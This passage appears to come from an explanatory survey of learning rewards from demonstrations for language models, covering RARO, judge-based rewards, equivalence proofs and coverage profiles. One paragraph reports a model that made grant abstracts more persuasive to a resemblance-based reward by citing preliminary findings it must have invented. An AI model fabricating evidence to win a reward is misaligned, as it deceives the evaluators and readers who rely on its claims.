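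Even when people share misconceptions, the model can outperform its sources if each person writes mostly about what they know. Suppose one author is right about law 90% of the time and about medicine 30% of the time, and another is the reverse. Each averages 60% over the two subjects. If both write equally about each subject, a clone at a temperature of 1 also scores 60%. If each writes 90% of their text on their own subject, the clone scores $0.9 \cdot 0.9 + 0.1 \cdot 0.3 = 84\%$ at the same temperature. The earlier proof does not apply because it assumes all demonstrators face the same situations equally often.

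In experiments by Abreu and colleagues, this kind of specialisation gave near-perfect accuracy with enough demonstrators, even when each knew only 1% of the facts. Questions were harder when no single demonstrator knew all the facts needed to answer them. A larger model answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it answered over 60% correctly.

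### Learning a reward from written answers

People usually publish an answer without the reasoning behind it, so supervised fine-tuning on written answers trains the model to answer immediately. Training a model to reason first by cloning these answers would require summing the answer's probability over every possible line of reasoning, which is impractical. IRL avoids this sum by learning a reward for answers and using reinforcement learning to find reasoning that leads to high-reward answers.

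Interest in this approach grew in 2024, when papers such as *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (2024) proposed learning a reward model from the demonstrations used for SFT. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, extended it to reasoning. Their method, RARO, uses one language model both as the policy and as a critic that compares answers. Each round has four steps:

1. The policy receives a question from the dataset and writes several attempts, each with reasoning followed by an answer.
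2. The critic receives the question, the demonstrator's answer and one of the policy's answers, without labels. After some reasoning of its own, it picks the answer it attributes to the demonstrator or declares a tie.
3. The policy earns 1 if the critic picks the policy's answer and a smaller reward for a tie. The critic earns 1 for picking the demonstrator's answer and a smaller reward for a tie.
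4. Reinforcement learning makes choices with above-average rewards more likely in both roles. The critic also practises on pairs from earlier rounds, so that it does not forget old mistakes.

In one setting, a tie earns the critic 0.55 and the policy 0.6, so the critic does best to declare a tie whenever its confidence is below 55%. If four attempts at a question earn 1, 0.6, 0 and 0, their average is 0.4, so the first two become more likely and the others less likely. Without the tie option, the critic must guess between equally good answers, which gives the policy a random reward. In an experiment on mathematics problems, removing the option lowered accuracy from 41.3% to 38.6%.

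Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks with versions of Qwen2.5, an open-weight language model. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals 24. DeepMath is a collection of mathematics problems, and the third task is writing poems. The last column of the table shows results for reinforcement learning with a program that checks the answers. For poetry, the figures show how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the human one.

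| Task and model size | Before training | SFT | RARO | Answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 29.6% | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

Part of RARO's advantage comes from reasoning before answering. When the experimenters had the larger model write reasoning for the DeepMath answers and then cloned both the reasoning and the answers, accuracy rose to 48.6%, 8.9 points below RARO. On Countdown, the same approach reached only 12.5%. RARO did not outperform its demonstrators on poetry, where GPT-5 preferred the human poem three times out of four.

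### A separate judge

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate language model as a judge, which works much like the discriminator in GAIL. The judge estimates the probability that an answer came from the dataset, and this probability is the policy's only reward. The judge has no access to the policy's reasoning. The table gives accuracy on three tasks: multiplying four-digit numbers, a programming version of Countdown, and working out a molecule's formula from SMILES, a text code for its structure.

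| Task | SFT | Smaller judge | Larger judge | Answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.5% | 86.1% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| Countdown with code | 44.9% | 71.8% | 87.8% | 85.8% |
| Molecular formula | 94.5% | 77.3% | 81.6% | 67.9% |

SFT failed almost completely at multiplication, presumably because it is hard to give an eight-digit product without writing out the steps. SFT did best on molecular formulas, where Bou and colleagues suggest that explicit reasoning matters less. The learned reward's small lead over the answer checker on the first two tasks is not strong evidence that it is better, because the runs with a judge lasted longer and the table reports the best score during each run.

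On molecular formulas, the judge may have helped by giving partial credit. A checker gives every wrong answer zero, so the policy learns nothing from a question it always gets wrong. The judge can give a nearly correct answer a higher score than one that is far off.

As in GAIL, the reward measures resemblance to the demonstrations. In the multiplication task, this reward leads to correct answers only because the reference products are exact.

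A test on grant proposals shows the difference between resemblance and quality. The model wrote an abstract from only a title, and biomedical researchers tried to tell it from the real one. They chose the generated abstract as the real one in 55% of comparisons, up from 44% before training. The abstracts had become more persuasive partly by citing preliminary findings, which the model must have invented because it had no results to draw on.

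Other methods learn different kinds of reward. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) infers a reward for individual reasoning steps, which requires demonstrations that include the reasoning. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) bases the reward on a small set of features of each response, much as Abbeel and Ng did for driving. This makes the reward easier to inspect, and the method improved models both with and without earlier SFT. Kim and colleagues' test with arithmetic tools is unusual because it used deliberately imperfect demonstrators.

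### How a reward can help without new data

A reward model trained on demonstrations cannot contain more information about the demonstrators than the demonstrations do, and the answers the policy generates during training add none. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) formalise this objection to learning a reward first in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They prove that learning a reward first leads to the same policy as fitting the data directly if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of functions and training finds the exact optimum. They mainly study preference data, where people choose between two answers, but argue that the same reasoning applies to SFT.

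One of their proofs concerns SPIN, a method that raises the probability of demonstrated answers and lowers that of the model's own. In a simplified version, the second part has no effect on average, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y)\big] = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\nabla \pi(y)}{\pi(y)} = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

What remains is the SFT update. Generating extra answers therefore doesn't help by itself.

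Swamy and colleagues think the benefit comes from tasks where checking an answer is simpler than producing one. In Countdown, the rule "use each number once and make 24" is short, while a policy that writes a correct expression for any four numbers is complicated. Many policies fit a limited set of demonstrations, but a learner that starts by learning a simple reward searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, and these are more likely to work on new questions. This method adds no data, only the assumption that a simple reward explains the task.

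RARO's results are broadly consistent with this explanation. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, RARO came within 3.3 points of the answer checker on Countdown, where checking is easy, but fell 9.6 points short on DeepMath, where checking can be as hard as solving the problem. The tasks differ in other ways too, so this is weak evidence. The judges in Bou and colleagues' experiments also complicate the argument, because they are pretrained language models, some much larger than the policy, and can contribute knowledge of arithmetic or chemistry that the demonstrations lack.

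In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) extract the reward from the SFT model itself instead of using a separate judge. They prove that SFT is a special case of inverse Q-learning, so the trained model already implies a reward for each token. This resembles the link between log-probabilities and advantages in soft Q-learning. Models trained further with reinforcement learning on these rewards consistently outperformed the original SFT models on instruction-following tests. There would be little reason to expect this gain if the equivalence theorems held exactly in practice.

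### Why a lower loss can mislead

Developers often fine-tune a cloned model further with real rewards. Wagenmaker and colleagues cite five papers from 2025, with lead authors Springer, Zeng, Jin, Feng Chen and Fan Chen, as evidence that a clone's cross-entropy (the cloning loss on new text) does not predict its performance after fine-tuning, although it is a natural criterion for choosing which clone to start from. A low loss can even go with worse results, because the model may become overconfident.

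Suppose each problem in a set has one correct answer, and a demonstrator always gives it. Clone A gives the correct answer a probability of ¼ on every problem. Clone B is always right on 95% of the problems, but on the rest it gives the correct answer a probability of one in a million.

| | Clone A | Clone B |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| Problems solved with one attempt | 25% | 95% |
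| Problems solved within 16 attempts | 99% | 95% |

Clone B has the lower loss and does much better on the first attempt. But once training with rewards begins, clone A will soon find a correct answer to almost every problem, while clone B will almost never be rewarded on the problems it gets wrong.

The last lead author's paper, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measures this with a coverage profile,

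$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \mathbb{P}_{y \sim \pi_D}\!\left[\frac{\pi_D(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right],$$

the share of the demonstrator's answers $y$ to prompts $x$ that the clone makes at least $N$ times less likely than the demonstrator does. Lower is better. For $N = 16$, it is 0 for clone A and 0.05 for clone B. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that a low value is both necessary and sufficient for success when the model makes about $N$ attempts and a checker picks the best.

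They also trained models on a graph-reasoning task. The clone's divergence from the demonstrator, which differs from cross-entropy only by a constant, fell throughout training, but coverage sometimes got worse. When the model had many attempts, coverage predicted success better than divergence did. Choosing among saved versions of the model with a tournament designed to favour coverage gave better results than choosing the one with the lowest divergence. Sun and Song's robots similarly performed best when fine-tuning started from a version saved midway through pretraining.

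These results are a reason not to compare finished clones by their cross-entropy loss, but not a reason to avoid training on it. The paper's main theorem is that minimising cross-entropy improves coverage, and does so faster than it improves the loss itself.

With poor demonstrators, good average coverage may not be enough. The porter described earlier takes each of two lifts on 2% of trips, and only one of the lifts earns a reward. A clone trained without examples of either lift misses only 4% of the porter's behaviour, so its coverage profile is 0.04, slightly better than clone B's. But the missing 4% includes the only action that earns a reward. The guarantee of Chen, Huang and colleagues divides the coverage profile by the demonstrator's success rate, which gives $0.04/0.02 = 2$. This bound is useless because a failure rate cannot exceed 1. If the porter had succeeded on half of the trips,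 the same coverage would have limited failures to 8%.

Wagenmaker and colleagues' stricter condition, which requires coverage of every action the demonstrator might take, would detect the missing lift. They argue that when data is scarce, posterior cloning would fix such gaps but the training changes that Chen, Huang and colleagues propose would not. They leave open how posterior cloning would affect language models.
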